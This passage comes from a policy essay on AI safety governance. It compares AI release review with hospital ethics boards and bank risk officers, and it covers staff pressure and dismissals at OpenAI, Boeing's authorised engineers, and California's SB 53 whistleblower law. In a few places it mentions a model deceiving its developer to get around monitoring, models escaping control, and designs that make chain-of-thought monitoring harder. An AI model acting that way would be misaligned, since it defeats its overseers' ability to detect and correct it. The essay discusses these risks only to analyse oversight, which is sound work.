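All three boards in Kutz's test were "independent", meaning private and not part of the organisation whose research they reviewed. GAO found that the share of research on certain experimental drugs reviewed by such boards rose from 25% in 2012 to 48% in 2021. Over the same period the number of independent boards fell, largely because of mergers, some involving private equity investors.

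A university board may go easy on a study because the university wants the grant. An independent board doesn't share in the grant, but it earns money by reviewing studies, and a company that dislikes its decisions can take its next study elsewhere. Senator Warren's office (2023) argued that private equity had made these conflicts of interest worse. That is plausible, but independent boards can still reject a study, as two of the three in the undercover test did. GAO did not show that university boards protect people better than independent boards do.

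Nobody has shown how much harm either kind prevents. GAO found that neither of the two federal agencies overseeing the boards had assessed how well the boards protect participants, partly because no validated measures existed. The University of Pennsylvania's *The Problem* calls such assessments long overdue. They are hard to do because almost every risky study in the system needs a board's approval, so there is no obvious comparison group. Deaths like Roche's are also rare, so a careless board could go for years without one. Inspectors can check whether a board keeps minutes and follows its procedures, but a board could do both and still approve dangerous studies.

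Many researchers suspect, with some reason, that the boards produce little except delay and paperwork. Kutz cites a 1996 GAO report which found that some boards spent only a minute or two on each study, mostly on the consent form. Coast improved the wording of a consent form for a device that didn't exist. The government accepted part of this criticism in 2017, when it revised the Common Rule to exempt more kinds of research and end periodic reviews of certain minimal-risk studies.

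But to the applicant, the animal data and the incision diagram were paperwork too, and the reviewers stopped a dangerous study by asking for them. Looking up hexamethonium would have delayed the asthma study very little. Paperwork is useful when reviewers need it to make their decision and read it.

Delay can still do harm, since patients may wait longer for a good treatment. A veto also makes an overcautious committee harder to correct. The usual remedy is to send only serious risks to the full committee. An AI developer could have its whole committee review a new frontier model and let one reviewer clear a small update, much as a single board member can approve minor changes to a study. At Hopkins, however, the boards routinely used this faster procedure for changes that were too big for it. A developer that adopts a similar procedure would need somebody, perhaps an internal auditor, to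 check which launches go through it.

### Risk officers in the financial crisis

A bank makes money by taking risks that its chief risk officer has to limit, so the officer's position is much like that of a safety executive at an AI company. Ellul and Yerramilli (2012) examined whether American banks with more powerful risk officers and more attentive boards took fewer dangerous risks, in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2013.

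Power is hard to observe from outside, so they built an index from facts in public filings. Four of its six parts concern the risk officer:

- whether the bank has one;
- whether he or she is an executive officer;
- whether he or she is among the five highest-paid executives;
- how his or her pay, leaving out shares and options, compares with the chief executive's total pay.

The other two parts are whether any independent director on the board's risk committee has experience in banking and finance, and whether the committee meets more often than the average one. The researchers then combined the six parts using principal component analysis, a statistical method that derives the weights from patterns in the data, so they didn't have to choose the weights themselves.

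Pay is a rough measure of a risk officer's power, and Ellul and Yerramilli often had to guess it. Companies publish the pay of only their five top earners, and the risk officer was among them in about a fifth of cases. For the rest, the researchers assumed the officer earned slightly less than the fifth-highest earner. This probably makes some weak risk officers look stronger than they were, which should make any effect of real power harder to find.

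The sample was 72 listed bank holding companies (the parent companies of banks), which together held 78% of the American banking system's assets in 2007. The main outcome was "tail risk", a bank's average share price loss on the worst 5% of trading days (about 12) in a year.

Banks with stronger risk management in 2005 and 2006 did better in the crisis of 2007 and 2008. An increase of one standard deviation in an index of risk management strength, roughly a typical difference between two banks, was associated with 10.64% lower tail risk. A bank that would otherwise have lost 10% on an average bad day would have lost about 8.9%. The difference is modest, but the stronger banks also had fewer bad loans, higher profits and better share returns. Ellul and Yerramilli warn against relying on the exact figures, which come from a simple comparison of banks in two very unusual years.

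The comparison also doesn't show whether the risk officers caused any of this. A cautious bank might both avoid risky mortgages and promote its risk officer, so the officer's rank would be a result of the bank's caution. There is some evidence for this. The banks with the biggest losses in the Russian financial crisis of 1998 had weaker risk management over the next decade, and they didn't strengthen it more than other banks did. Even large losses don't seem to have changed how they did business.

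To deal with this problem, the study compared each bank with itself between 1995 and 2010. When a bank's index rose by one standard deviation, its tail risk in the following year was 13.2% lower. A permanent culture of caution can't explain that result, because it would have been there before the index rose. But a change of mood could, since newly frightened directors might sell risky assets and promote the risk officer in the same year.

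Ellul and Yerramilli tried to rule this out with an instrumental variable, something that affects a bank's risk management but should have no other effect on its risk. They used the average rise in the index among other banks of similar size between 1998 and 2000, and the result still held. The method is valid only if these other banks' reorganisations affected a bank's risk solely through its own risk management. That is debatable, because banks of similar size faced many of the same competitors and the same change in banking law. The researchers conclude only that shifting attitudes to risk can't explain the whole effect, which seems about right. The study is decent evidence that strong risk management helps, but it doesn't establish how much.

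The study also doesn't show that a powerful risk officer is enough. When the researchers separated the officer's relative pay from the quality of the board's oversight, the lower tail risk and smaller share of bad loans during the crisis seemed to come mainly from board oversight. The officer's pay mattered more for profits. When they compared each bank with itself over time, neither had a clear effect on its own. By 2008 every bank in the sample had a chief risk officer, yet some still did far worse than others. An AI developer probably shouldn't expect much from creating a similar position if it does nothing else.

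### What an AI developer could copy

The veto would be the easiest feature to copy. OpenAI could delete the passage that lets management decide without the Safety Advisory Group and require the group's approval for any release. To guard against an overcautious group, it could let the board of directors, but not the chief executive, overrule a refusal with written reasons. Management could later reverse these changes, so the company would also have to give the board control over amendments. Even then, the rule would be easier to undo than section 46.112.

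An AI developer that copied the review boards' rules on independence would appoint at least one outsider and keep people out of decisions in which they have a stake. Under those rules, Jared Kaplan could probably have answered questions about the Anthropic models he had helped to build, but not taken part in reviewing them. Committee members who own shares in the company may lose money if a launch is delayed, and they have reason to please management if it decides each year whether to reappoint them. A developer could instead pay its reviewers a fixed salary and have the board of directors appoint them for longer terms.

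An AI developer's internal committee should be able to get better information than most review boards, which mostly see what applicants send them. The committee can read the test logs itself if it has the authority to do so without first asking the product team, and few enough cases to have time. The bank study suggests that the directors above the committee should meet often and include someone who understands the business.

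A company can't recreate an outside sanction on its own. It can invite outsiders to inspect its work, but it can also stop inviting them. Johns Hopkins had no choice when a federal office halted research worth $300 million. The fines under SB 53 are small by comparison. Federal regulators supervised all 72 banking companies in Ellul and Yerramilli's sample, so the study doesn't show how much a strong risk officer would achieve without that supervision.

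## Commercial pressure and the power of management over safety staff

A safety reviewer at an AI company usually works for the people whose launches she reviews. They decide her pay and promotion, how much computing power her team gets and whether she keeps her job. They are also competing with other companies to launch first. Suppose the engineer who noticed the outdated biological-weapons test now sits on the company's safety committee. She can vote on the launch, but her manager still has power over her career.

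### The pressures on a reviewer

Competition over release dates mostly affects how people judge problems they already know about. DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, a reprint of a New York Times report, gives an example from the months before the Hugging Face incident. Two OpenAI employees emailed top executives to say the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. According to the employees, the company added no new protections. OpenAI says it takes such reports seriously and recognises "a need to move faster" on security.

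In this case, somebody noticed the problem and reported it to people who could fix it, but those people decided that the schedule mattered more. They may not have broken any written rule, because OpenAI had perhaps never promised to monitor every training run. Competition also weakens the rules themselves, as when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause unilaterally.

A planned share offering gives a developer more reason to avoid delay. According to The Indian Express's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*, extra security could complicate OpenAI's and Anthropic's plans to sell shares to the public for the first time. Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". This pressure is probably strongest at the sanction step, when somebody has to hold back a finished product that investors are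 waiting for. But a developer can resist it, as OpenAI did when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra despite its plans to sell shares.

Pay in company shares gives the reviewer a personal reason to judge leniently. If she owns $3 million in shares and postponing the launch would lower their price by 2%, postponement would cost her $60,000. Her shares also give her a reason to be cautious, because she would lose the whole $3 million if the model caused a disaster that ruined the company. If postponement would remove that danger, and she thought only about her shares, she would postpone when the chance of ruin was above 2%, because her expected loss from launching would then be more than $60,000.

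Few people would accept a 2% chance of catastrophe to avoid a short delay. Giving the decision-maker more shares wouldn't help, because her losses from a delay and from a catastrophe would grow in proportion, leaving the threshold at 2%. Her calculation also ignores harm to everyone else, unless the company has to pay for it.

A safety team that lacks the computing power to run its experiments finds fewer problems, so management has fewer warnings to overrule. OpenAI had promised 20% of its computing power to its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems much more capable than people. Jan Leike, who led the team with Ilya Sutskever, complained when he left in May 2024 that the team had been "struggling for compute", according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*. OpenAI replied that it didn't yet know when it would reach its safety standard for releases,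 and that "it's ok if that pushes out release timelines", according to Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024).

Management's control over information affects whether safety staff detect problems and how they judge them. An engineer can compare test dates only if she can open the test logs, and the rest of her committee may see only a summary written by the product team. Management's power to promote and dismiss people mostly affects reporting. An engineer who expects to lose her job for reporting a problem may keep it to herself, or mention it so gently that nobody acts.

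### The November 2023 board crisis

In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. According to later reports that Transformer collected, Altman had allegedly misled one director into thinking that a second wanted a third removed. Sutskever, also a board member, had reportedly compiled 20 examples of Altman misleading the company's executives. If these reports are true, the board had a good reason to act, because directors can't oversee a chief executive who gives them false information.

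About 95% of the staff then signed a letter demanding that the board reinstate Altman and resign. They threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. Altman was back within five days. Sutskever had reportedly played a key part in removing him but later supported his return, according to Silicon UK's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked at OpenAI at the time, told Fortune (2024) that three directors who cared about the safety of advanced AI lost their seats.

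OpenAI's board had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but the company would have lost most of its value if its staff had left, so the employees could overrule the directors without a formal vote.

Signing the letter didn't necessarily mean opposing safety. The board explained itself very badly, and many employees liked and trusted Altman. They also had money at stake, because OpenAI had been arranging a sale of employee shares that valued the company at about $86 billion. Kokotajlo, Leike and at least two other colleagues known for their concern about safety appear not to have signed. Yet Leike called on the board to resign, so even people who worried about safety could think the directors had mishandled the situation. The dispute was also about honesty, not about a particular model or a skipped test.

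Still, a board that wants to stop a dangerous launch could face the same threat, and staff with shares would again have a financial reason to support the chief executive. The board would have a better chance of stopping the launch if it could immediately show employees the evidence of danger. Directors can prepare by having important warnings and test results written down before any crisis.

Altman regained his board seat in March 2024, after an investigation found that his conduct "did not mandate removal". The Washington Post reported that employees had no confidential way to give the investigators information, so the new board may have had the same difficulty as the old one in learning what staff knew.

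### The 2024 exit agreements

Transformer counted eight safety staff who left OpenAI over the following months, including Leike, Sutskever and Kokotajlo. Former employees are often a company's best-informed critics, and their manager can no longer fire them. But Vox reported in May 2024 that OpenAI's exit papers included a promise not to criticise the company, and that people who refused to sign could lose their vested equity, the shares they had already earned.

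If the engineer had $3 million in vested shares, telling the public about the outdated test could cost her all $3 million. Kokotajlo refused to sign and accepted losing his equity, which he put at about 85% of his family's net worth. Few people would give up that much. Altman said that he was embarrassed by the provision and hadn't known about it, and he promised to change the papers.

That summer, whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets. According to Engadget's *OpenAI whistleblowers call for SEC probe into NDAs*, they alleged that OpenAI's agreements also required employees to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities. OpenAI answered that its policy protected employees' right to make such disclosures and that it had removed the ban on criticism from its exit papers.

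Management still had influence over what current employees could publish after the ban ended. Kokotajlo complained of a "chilling effect" on research about the risks of advanced AI and said that the company's communications and lobbying staff had gained influence over publication. Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who left in October 2024, also wrote that OpenAI had placed tighter limits on his published research, according to Fortune (2024). A company has to review some papers, if only to protect its secrets, but a reviewer who can't publish a warning depends more on managers' willingness to listen.

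In April 2024 OpenAI also dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher who had warned its board, and accused him of leaking information. He said he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. He also said that OpenAI had earlier given him a formal warning for sending the board a memo about weak security, according to the blogger Zvi's *OpenAI #8*. OpenAI denied that his criticism of its security had anything to do with the dismissal, according to SweClockers' *Open AI hackat*. In February 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed a senior safety executive who had opposed a plan for erotic content in ChatGPT. The company said she had discriminated against a male colleague, an accusation she called "absolutely false", according to KFGO's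 *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week*.

### The October 2026 dismissals

In early October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three more safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been its main technical contact for METR, which investigated the Hugging Face incident, and Balesni had also worked on the investigation. Wang co-led the company's work on safety cases.

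KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports the different reasons the three say OpenAI gave for firing them. It told Korbak that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, Balesni that he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations, and Wang that she had accessed an executive's email. Korbak says he got no details and nothing in writing.

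OpenAI said publicly that all three had violated "clear policies on handling sensitive information". In a statement that The Indian Express (2026) printed in full, it referred to "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the researchers had described. It didn't say what the breach was, because it generally keeps individual employment matters private. It also denied ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns. According to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026), the company told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct.

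The researchers gave their side in a letter to the board's Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and another advisory council. In Korbak, Wang and Balesni's *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they wrote that OpenAI was still working out its rules for outside investigators while Korbak was dealing with METR. They said Balesni had kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing anything. By their account, Wang had been given access to the executive's email for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it, but it had not done so. When she accidentally opened a sensitive message, she told the executive within minutes.

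They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside auditors, make sure people could still monitor its models' reasoning, and set clear rules for working with outsiders. OpenAI said it agreed with these recommendations. The three had written to the bodies that oversee safety at the company, but the public reply came from its "research leaders", who are part of management.

Later reporting suggested that a leak had led to the dismissals. On 1 September, The Information reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that made it more capable but showed less of its reasoning. Many recent models write out a "chain of thought", working notes that researchers read to see whether a model is planning something it shouldn't. The three had been campaigning inside OpenAI against designs that would make these notes less useful.

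According to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal report, OpenAI suspected the three of leaking model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher who had helped METR with its investigation. OpenAI's security team asked them to unlock their personal phones and found that some of the researchers had turned on disappearing messages in their Signal chats with him. A week later, OpenAI dismissed all three in separate meetings.

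Greenblatt denies leaking anything to The Information, and the three say they never gave confidential OpenAI information to anyone outside the company. Balesni says OpenAI had authorised him to talk to Greenblatt about a proposal to keep chains of thought readable, and that he shared a version without company secrets. OpenAI says it hadn't approved the use of Signal, but that this wasn't the only reason for the dismissals. It also says Wang's access to the email account wasn't in itself the problem.

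Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, thinks the reasons were probably pretexts, because they were weak and differed from person to person. The differences are not very strong evidence, though, because a leak investigation that searches several people's phones could easily find a different violation by each. OpenAI also had a legitimate secret to protect. Even Anthropic, which was giving METR's staff access similar to an employee's, told its own employees not to share model architectures with them.

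On the other hand, talking to outsiders was part of the researchers' jobs, and they were criticising the company on the subject of the leak. Both sides could be partly right if the three broke a rule that OpenAI enforces more strictly against its critics. It would help to know how the company treats other employees who use disappearing messages with outsiders, or to have someone independent examine its evidence.

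The dismissals can discourage reporting even if they were justified. Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem* notes that a company which had retaliated would have every reason to deny it, so OpenAI's denial can't reassure the remaining staff much. Korbak says that former colleagues are now afraid to raise concerns or talk to third parties. Wang worries that they will be "too afraid to tell the auditors what's really going on", as The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* reports. OpenAI gave four outside evaluators access in November, so it didn't use the case to exclude outsiders altogether. But even an evaluator who can read every log may need an employee to explain which ones matter.

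Twenty Democrats in the House of Representatives asked Altman on 29 October to promise not to dismiss staff who share safety information. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising concerns (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*), and noted that its reply to an earlier letter hadn't mentioned the staff warnings about monitoring. Such a promise would be better than nothing, but whether a dismissed employee could win in court depends mostly on what she reported and to whom.

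### Boeing's authorised engineers

These disputes at OpenAI involve only a handful of people, and it is hard to know how typical they are. There is better evidence from Boeing, which asked its safety reviewers about pressure. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft in the United States, lets some engineers on Boeing's payroll decide on the agency's behalf whether designs meet federal rules. These engineers have more authority than OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, because a Boeing manager can't sign the approval himself.

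Boeing surveyed these engineers in November 2016. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure published the results in its September 2020 report on the Boeing 737 MAX, an airliner that crashed in 2018 and again in 2019, killing 346 people. Of the respondents, 39% had perceived "potential undue pressure" and 29% were worried about what would happen to them if they reported it. Even when a company gives its reviewers legal authority, many may therefore be afraid to use it.

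Boeing was under clear commercial pressure. It was racing to compete with a plane Airbus had launched, and it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required pilots to train for the new model in a simulator. This gave Boeing a reason to play down differences from earlier 737s, including new flight-control software called MCAS. In one simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and judged the result catastrophic. The committee found that some of the authorised engineers knew about this test but didn't tell the FAA.

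The figure of 29% is high for people whose job is to object, and the survey is much more informative than a company's own statement that its staff are free to speak. However, it doesn't prove that pressure caused the crashes. The engineers may have disagreed about what counted as undue pressure, and a few probably meant ordinary arguments about deadlines. An AI developer could ask its safety staff the same questions anonymously and send the answers to the board.

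The crashes led shareholders to sue Boeing's directors and Congress to order an expert review of the company's safety culture and its system of authorised engineers. In February 2024, the expert panel reported that Boeing had reduced the opportunities for interference and retaliation by reorganising the management of these engineers. But managers could still retaliate through pay and through the rankings that decide whom to lay off first. The panel also found a "disconnect" between senior management and other employees on safety culture, and some interviewees doubted that the reporting systems would protect them.

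Moving safety reviewers to a different department is not enough if the people they review can still influence their pay. At an AI developer, the board's safety committee could set the reviewers' pay, approve any dismissal and hear the reviewer's side before it takes effect. The company would still need a way to dismiss a reviewer who really had leaked its secrets, but the managers she had criticised would no longer make that decision.

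### What staff can do together

Management can easily replace one reviewer, but not hundreds of researchers. Wiblin argues that public criticism and objections from staff have worked surprisingly well, partly because AI companies worry about losing the talent they need and partly because many people inside them want to do the right thing.

The 2023 letter is the clearest example of how much power staff have. Nearly everyone signed, they all made the same simple demand, and Microsoft's offer made their threat to leave believable. The board had given a vague reason for dismissing a popular chief executive, and it lost control of the company within days. OpenAI's management also gave a vague reason for dismissing three researchers in 2026, but it stood by its decision. The researchers had nothing like the same support, at least in public, and current employees hadn't commented at all when Zvi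 wrote *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*.

Resigning can draw attention to a problem, but it also removes the person who objected. Leike's resignation didn't save his team, which OpenAI broke up and spread across its research staff. *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees* (Morris, 2024) reports that within weeks the company announced a Safety and Security Committee, which Altman was to lead. He left the committee later that year, and it has since become an important check on management. But it doesn't replace the lost research team, and OpenAI may have created it for reasons other than Leike's resignation. An earlier group of OpenAI staff, including Dario Amodei, resigned and founded Anthropic, which gave worried researchers another place to work but also increased the competition OpenAI faced.

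The complaints about exit agreements did change a decision quickly. The terms were embarrassing once they became public, and OpenAI gave up little by dropping them. Open letters that ask for more have been less successful. In June 2024, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind asked AI companies to protect staff who speak about risks. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* complained that the signatories gave few details. The criticism was fair, but their main grievance was that confidentiality agreements stopped them from giving details.

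In April 2025, ten former OpenAI employees, with support from outside experts, asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to stop the company from moving control away from its nonprofit parent, according to ABC News' *Ex-OpenAI workers ask AGs to block for-profit conversion of ChatGPT maker*. The nonprofit kept control in the end. Their letter may have helped, but labour leaders and charities had also petitioned, so it's hard to say how much.

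*Pacing the Frontier*, the open letter of July 2026, had far more signatures. It called for an international effort to slow AI development so that safety research could keep up. Korbak and colleagues count 394 signatories from OpenAI alone. Wang put the total at 1,386 and guessed that this was 8–10% of all staff at frontier developers. That is a large number for a public letter, but most staff didn't sign, and signing didn't commit anyone to leave.

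Altman and Amodei endorsed "pacing" in September, after METR's report on the Hugging Face incident and the public resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher. The idea came from the letter, but it seems to have taken a scandal for executives to adopt it. Altman also promised to give outside evaluators more access, which was a real concession, though smaller than slowing down.

OpenAI's researchers were more successful later that month, when the company decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because of security concerns they had raised, according to DT Next. In the spring, executives had answered a similar warning by pointing to the release schedule. The researchers were no harder to replace by September, but the executives had since seen what could happen when they ignored a warning.

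## Legal protection for employees who report safety failures

An engineer who reports a skipped safety test usually acts alone, so if the company fires her for it, her remedy depends on whistleblower law. In California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, the main protection written for AI employees is in SB 53.

### What Californian staff can report

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) protects "covered employees", who are "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Such incidents include theft of model weights that leads to injury or property loss, and loss of control over a model, if this injures or kills someone. They also include a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if this materially increases the risk of catastrophe.

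Nobody knows yet how many people this definition covers. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by a legal think tank, points out that it could include everyone in information security, since they all help guard the weights. A court could also limit it to the few safety team members who work on catastrophic risks. The engineer who noticed the outdated biological-weapons test would probably qualify either way, because testing for such risks is her job.

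A covered employee can report a violation of SB 53's rules for developers, including the requirement that large frontier developers follow their own safety frameworks. She can also report a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. The risk must be that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion of damage to property, not counting falls in share prices. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

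The engineer needs "reasonable cause to believe" that her information shows such a danger or violation, but she doesn't have to be right. If she compared the dates in the test log and one was wrong, the law should still protect her. A rumour probably wouldn't be enough.

SB 53 also protects only reports made to certain recipients: California's attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over her, or another covered employee with the power to investigate or correct the problem. Telling her manager about the test is therefore protected, even if she never contacts the state, but telling a journalist or an outside evaluator is not. LawAI adds that "federal authority" may not include members of Congress.

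California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, protects employees in every industry who report suspected violations of the law to any government agency, to a superior or to a colleague who can investigate. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) describes SB 53 as protecting "employees" who report either violations or catastrophic risks. This is accurate in practice for violations, because section 1102.5 protects the employees SB 53 doesn't cover. But SB 53's protection for reporting dangers that break no law applies only to covered employees.

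SB 53 made a large developer's breach of its own framework a violation of state law, so an accountant who learns that the company skipped a required test can now report it under the general law, even though assessing AI risks isn't her job. Before 2026 she would have been reporting a breach of company policy, and the general law protects such reports only if the breach is also illegal.

### The anonymous channel

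Large frontier developers must also give covered employees a "reasonable" way to report problems anonymously inside the company. The developer must send the person who made a report monthly updates on the investigation, and must show officers and directors the reports and its responses at least every quarter. It doesn't have to show a report to an officer or director accused in it.

This could help the engineer bypass a manager who wants to launch on time. But the launch was a week away, and a quarterly report may not reach the board until long afterward. Anonymity is also hard to keep in a small team. If only four people had access to the test log, her manager could probably guess who had complained. LawAI notes that the law doesn't explicitly forbid companies from trying to find out who wrote a report.

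The channel is also open to some employees whom SB 53 does not protect against retaliation. An employee can use the channel if she believes in good faith that something is wrong, but to win a retaliation case under SB 53 she needs reasonable cause. Someone with an honest but poorly supported suspicion could use the channel correctly, lose her anonymity, and have no claim under SB 53 if the company punishes her.

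### What a court can do

An employee who sues for retaliation must first show by a preponderance of the evidence (more likely than not) that her report was a "contributing factor" in her dismissal. If she does, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a much higher standard, that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate reasons.

Suppose the product lead complained about the engineer's report in an email, and the next day asked the company to dismiss her for copying confidential files to her own laptop. The email would probably be enough to show that the report contributed to her dismissal. The company would then need strong evidence that it would have dismissed her for copying the files even if she had not made the report, such as records of dismissing other people for the same thing. It would probably lose if it usually gave employees a warning for this.

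California's general law works the same way. In *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes* (2022), a paint company's sales representative said he was fired for reporting that his supervisor had told him to spoil slow-selling paint by tinting it the wrong colour. The California Supreme Court held that an employee in his position doesn't have to prove that the employer's stated reason was a pretext. An employer with a genuine complaint about the employee can still lose if the report contributed to the dismissal and the complaint alone wouldn't have led to it. SB 53 uses nearly the same wording, so courts will probably read it the same way.

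SB 53 has two separate enforcement systems, so its remedies are easy to confuse. Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation TFAIA SB 53* (2025) mentions a civil penalty that the attorney general enforces. That penalty, of up to $1 million, applies when a developer fails to publish documents, report incidents, tell the truth or follow its framework. Employees can't sue for this penalty, and it doesn't apply to retaliation.

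SB 53 lets an employee who suffers retaliation sue, seek an injunction and recover her legal fees if she wins. The whistleblower section doesn't list damages or back pay, but it preserves every other remedy in state law, and LawAI expects a successful employee to receive damages. State officials can also fine an employer up to $10,000 for a violation of the whistleblower rules, which is trivial for a company with revenue above $500 million. A claim for several million dollars in lost salary and shares would be a better deterrent.

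SB 53 makes temporary injunctions fairly easy to get. A fired employee has to show reasonable cause to believe that a violation occurred, and the court must consider whether her dismissal would deter colleagues from speaking up. An appeal doesn't suspend the injunction. A judge could in principle give the employee her job back while the case continued, though the company could still discipline her for unrelated misconduct.

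But all this comes after the dismissal, and the launch was a week away, so even a fast order might arrive after the model went on sale. The order would also concern her job, not the missing test, so the company could reinstate her and leave the model on the market.

### When a researcher shares material with an evaluator

In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers after a dispute over contacts with outsiders, which shows how difficult these cases can be. A company might also dismiss a safety researcher for breaking its confidentiality rule by sending internal material to METR, which is evaluating the company's models.

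SB 53 bans company rules and contracts that prevent a covered employee from making a protected report. A company couldn't dismiss such an employee for sending the attorney general evidence of a framework violation, even if her contract required secrecy. But outside evaluators such as METR aren't on the law's list of recipients, so the company can usually enforce its confidentiality rule if she sends the evidence to them. This is a drawback, since METR would probably understand the material much better than the attorney general's staff.

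Her claim would be stronger if she had already raised the problem inside the company, because she could then argue that the company dismissed her for the internal report and used the contact with METR as an excuse. The OpenAI researchers say they raised concerns internally. According to Hindustan Times, Mikita Balesni discussed his proposal for keeping models' reasoning readable with a board member and a senior executive. Tomek Korbak says he warned colleagues that METR wouldn't get enough access.

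A court would have to decide whether the law covers such warnings. A model design that makes reasoning harder to read may be dangerous, but no California law forbids it. The researcher would need evidence that the design created a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, or that it broke a promise in the company's framework. If the framework promised that evaluators could read the model's reasoning and managers withheld it, she could report a violation. If it promised only to "work with third parties", she would have much less to report.

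If the researcher's internal warning qualified for legal protection, the next dispute would be about whether the company had authorised her to communicate with METR. If it had instructed her in writing to work with METR through a particular channel, it would find it hard to object to her using that channel. OpenAI and the researchers it dismissed disagree about what the company had approved. Even in an authorised conversation, the researcher could share something without permission, so the court would also need to know what she sent.

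Disappearing messages, which some of the OpenAI researchers used, make that harder to establish. Korbak calls them a "basic security best practice" in Silicon Valley, and he may be right. Once the messages are gone, neither the company nor the researcher can show whether she leaked a secret. The missing evidence could hurt her until she proves that her report contributed to the dismissal. After that, it should hurt the company more, because the company then has the burden of proof.

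If a company dismisses an employee a month after she gives a warning, the warning might be the reason. But if a newspaper published the company's secrets in the same month, a leak investigation would also explain the date, which makes the timing weaker evidence of retaliation. The lack of written reasons, which the three OpenAI researchers complained about, could make a judge suspicious if the company later gave a more elaborate explanation. It doesn't prove retaliation, because employers often say little on their lawyers' advice.

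Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) write in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that almost no one can prove that the dismissal of an OpenAI safety executive was retaliation. The company usually has the best evidence, such as messages between managers, records of other investigations and drafts of the dismissal decision. An employee can get these through discovery, but only after she sues. Managers who want to get rid of a critic may also wait until she makes a real mistake, and safety researchers have many chances to make one because they handle secrets every day.

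### Contractors and lawful dangers

Californian whistleblower law doesn't protect the people who do much of the testing that could uncover a problem. AI companies often hire contractors to attack their models and look for weaknesses, but both SB 53 and the state's general whistleblower law cover only employees. LawAI thinks that some long-term, full-time contractors could persuade a court that they should count as employees. The staff of an outside evaluator have no protection if the developer retaliates by ending the evaluator's contract. Californian law also doesn't cover researchers employed under another country's law, probably including many at Google DeepMind's head office in London.

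*California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments to SB 53 narrowed which employees it protects. "Illusion" seems too strong, given the protection the general law adds, but it is accurate for employees outside the safety teams who see a danger that breaks no law. If the engineer's framework requires tests only "as appropriate", the old test result may not violate anything. As a covered employee, she can still report it if she has reason to think the model could help somebody kill more than 50 people. A colleague in marketing who noticed the same thing could not rely on either law.

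The threshold also excludes smaller but still serious harm. LawAI observes that a risk of 49 deaths wouldn't qualify, while New York protects employees who report a substantial danger to even one person. SB 53 excludes a cyberattack that a human directs, however large, so an employee who found that criminals could use a model to shut down hospitals might have no catastrophic risk to report. It also excludes lawful activity by the federal government. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* objects that the federal government's nuclear tests in Nevada were lawful but greatly harmed people's health.

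SB 53 could accept a lower threshold of harm without much risk to trade secrets, because it already limits the recipients of reports to officials and people inside the company, who can keep a secret. Narrow categories would be easier to justify if employees could report to anyone, because employees disagree about what is dangerous, and a company couldn't keep many secrets if every such disagreement gave someone a right to disclose them.

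A protected report may also prompt no action. California's attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when a developer creates a danger without breaking the law, according to LawAI. The state's Office of Emergency Services, which receives companies' incident reports, has no clear power to make those companies change anything. Starting in January 2027, the attorney general must publish a yearly summary of the AI whistleblower reports his office has reviewed. The first summary should give the first official indication of how much employees use the law.

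### The federal bill and the EU directive

A bill in Congress would close several of these gaps. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with senators from both parties. According to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026), it would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report security weaknesses, violations of federal law, or a company's failure to respond properly to a danger that AI poses to the public. An employee could therefore report an ignored danger without having to show that the company broke a law or that the danger could kill a certain number of people.

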